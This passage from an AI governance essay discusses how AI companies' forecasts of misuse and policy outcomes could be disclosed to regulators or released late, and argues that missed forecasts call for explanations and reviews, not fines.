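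Those forecasts could go to a regulator in confidence. California's SB 53 already requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The office could receive forecasts of weapons-related misuse in the same way.

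The public would then depend on officials to notice when a forecast was wrong and act on it. Governments have a poor record of following up even their own predictions, as the UK's overdue reviews show. The regulator could reduce this problem by scoring each confidential forecast against the "no change" benchmark and publishing the score without the underlying numbers. Readers could see whether the company understood its rules, but they couldn't judge whether the level of misuse was acceptable.

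Delayed release gives up less. If the company seals its forecast and opens it six months after the result, most attackers will learn about safeguards it has already replaced. But outsiders can't question a sealed forecast before the rule takes effect. A fixed opening date is essential, because a company can always find a security reason to wait longer.

### What should follow a miss

Fining companies for misses would be a mistake. A company that makes thirty well-calibrated 90% forecasts a year will miss about three. At $1 million per miss, it would pay about $3 million a year, while a rival that published uselessly wide ranges would pay nothing. The first company would soon widen its ranges or forecast only outcomes it controls. It would also have a much stronger reason to reject borderline appeals in the last week of June.

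Anthropic's safety policy had a comparable problem. Under the earlier versions, a model that crossed a capability threshold triggered very costly safeguards or a pause in development. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that this gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. In the 2026 version, the consequences are too mild, because missing a public goal would only "reflect poorly" on Anthropic.

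A missed forecast hurts a company's reputation only if people notice it. Researchers found the passage about Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard within hours, but few journalists would write about a refusal rate 0.4 points above the forecast range. If nobody reacts, the policy team has little reason to spend an afternoon on a forecast when it could copy last year's numbers in ten minutes.

A company should at least explain each miss. In October 2024, Anthropic reported four ways it had fallen short of its safety policy and explained each one. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month interval ended. It judged that none of the lapses had created more than minimal risk, then extended the interval to six months, arguing that this would avoid rushed and lower-quality tests. The argument is plausible, but a critic could reply that Anthropic had missed a deadline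 by three days and then given itself three more months. A company should therefore explain a miss separately from making any change to the rule, and the auditor should see the explanation before the company publishes it.

Results that are better than forecast need an explanation too. If the campaign audit found only 90 deceptive conversations when the lab expected about 200, the new rule might be working very well, or the reviewers might be missing more of them.

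If results are much worse than forecast, the lab should review the policy. It could register the trigger in advance, for instance an audit count of 400, twice the January figure. The review would compare keeping, changing and withdrawing the rule, and the lab would publish its decision within 60 days. The lab should be free to keep the rule, since misuse may have doubled everywhere because of an election. If repeal were automatic, staff who liked the rule would make timid forecasts to protect it.

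Penalties make sense for conduct that the company fully controls, such as withholding a result, changing a definition without saying so or giving the auditor incomplete data. In a voluntary scheme, the auditor can do no more than report such conduct publicly. If legislators amended SB 53 to require forecasts, the law's existing fines of up to $1 million per violation could apply.

A company could follow every rule and still forecast badly. If its forecasts score worse over several policy changes than predicting "no change" each time, it could be required to put the outside panel's forecast first in its announcements, with its own underneath. This would embarrass the policy team a little, and the team could get its forecast back on top by forecasting better.
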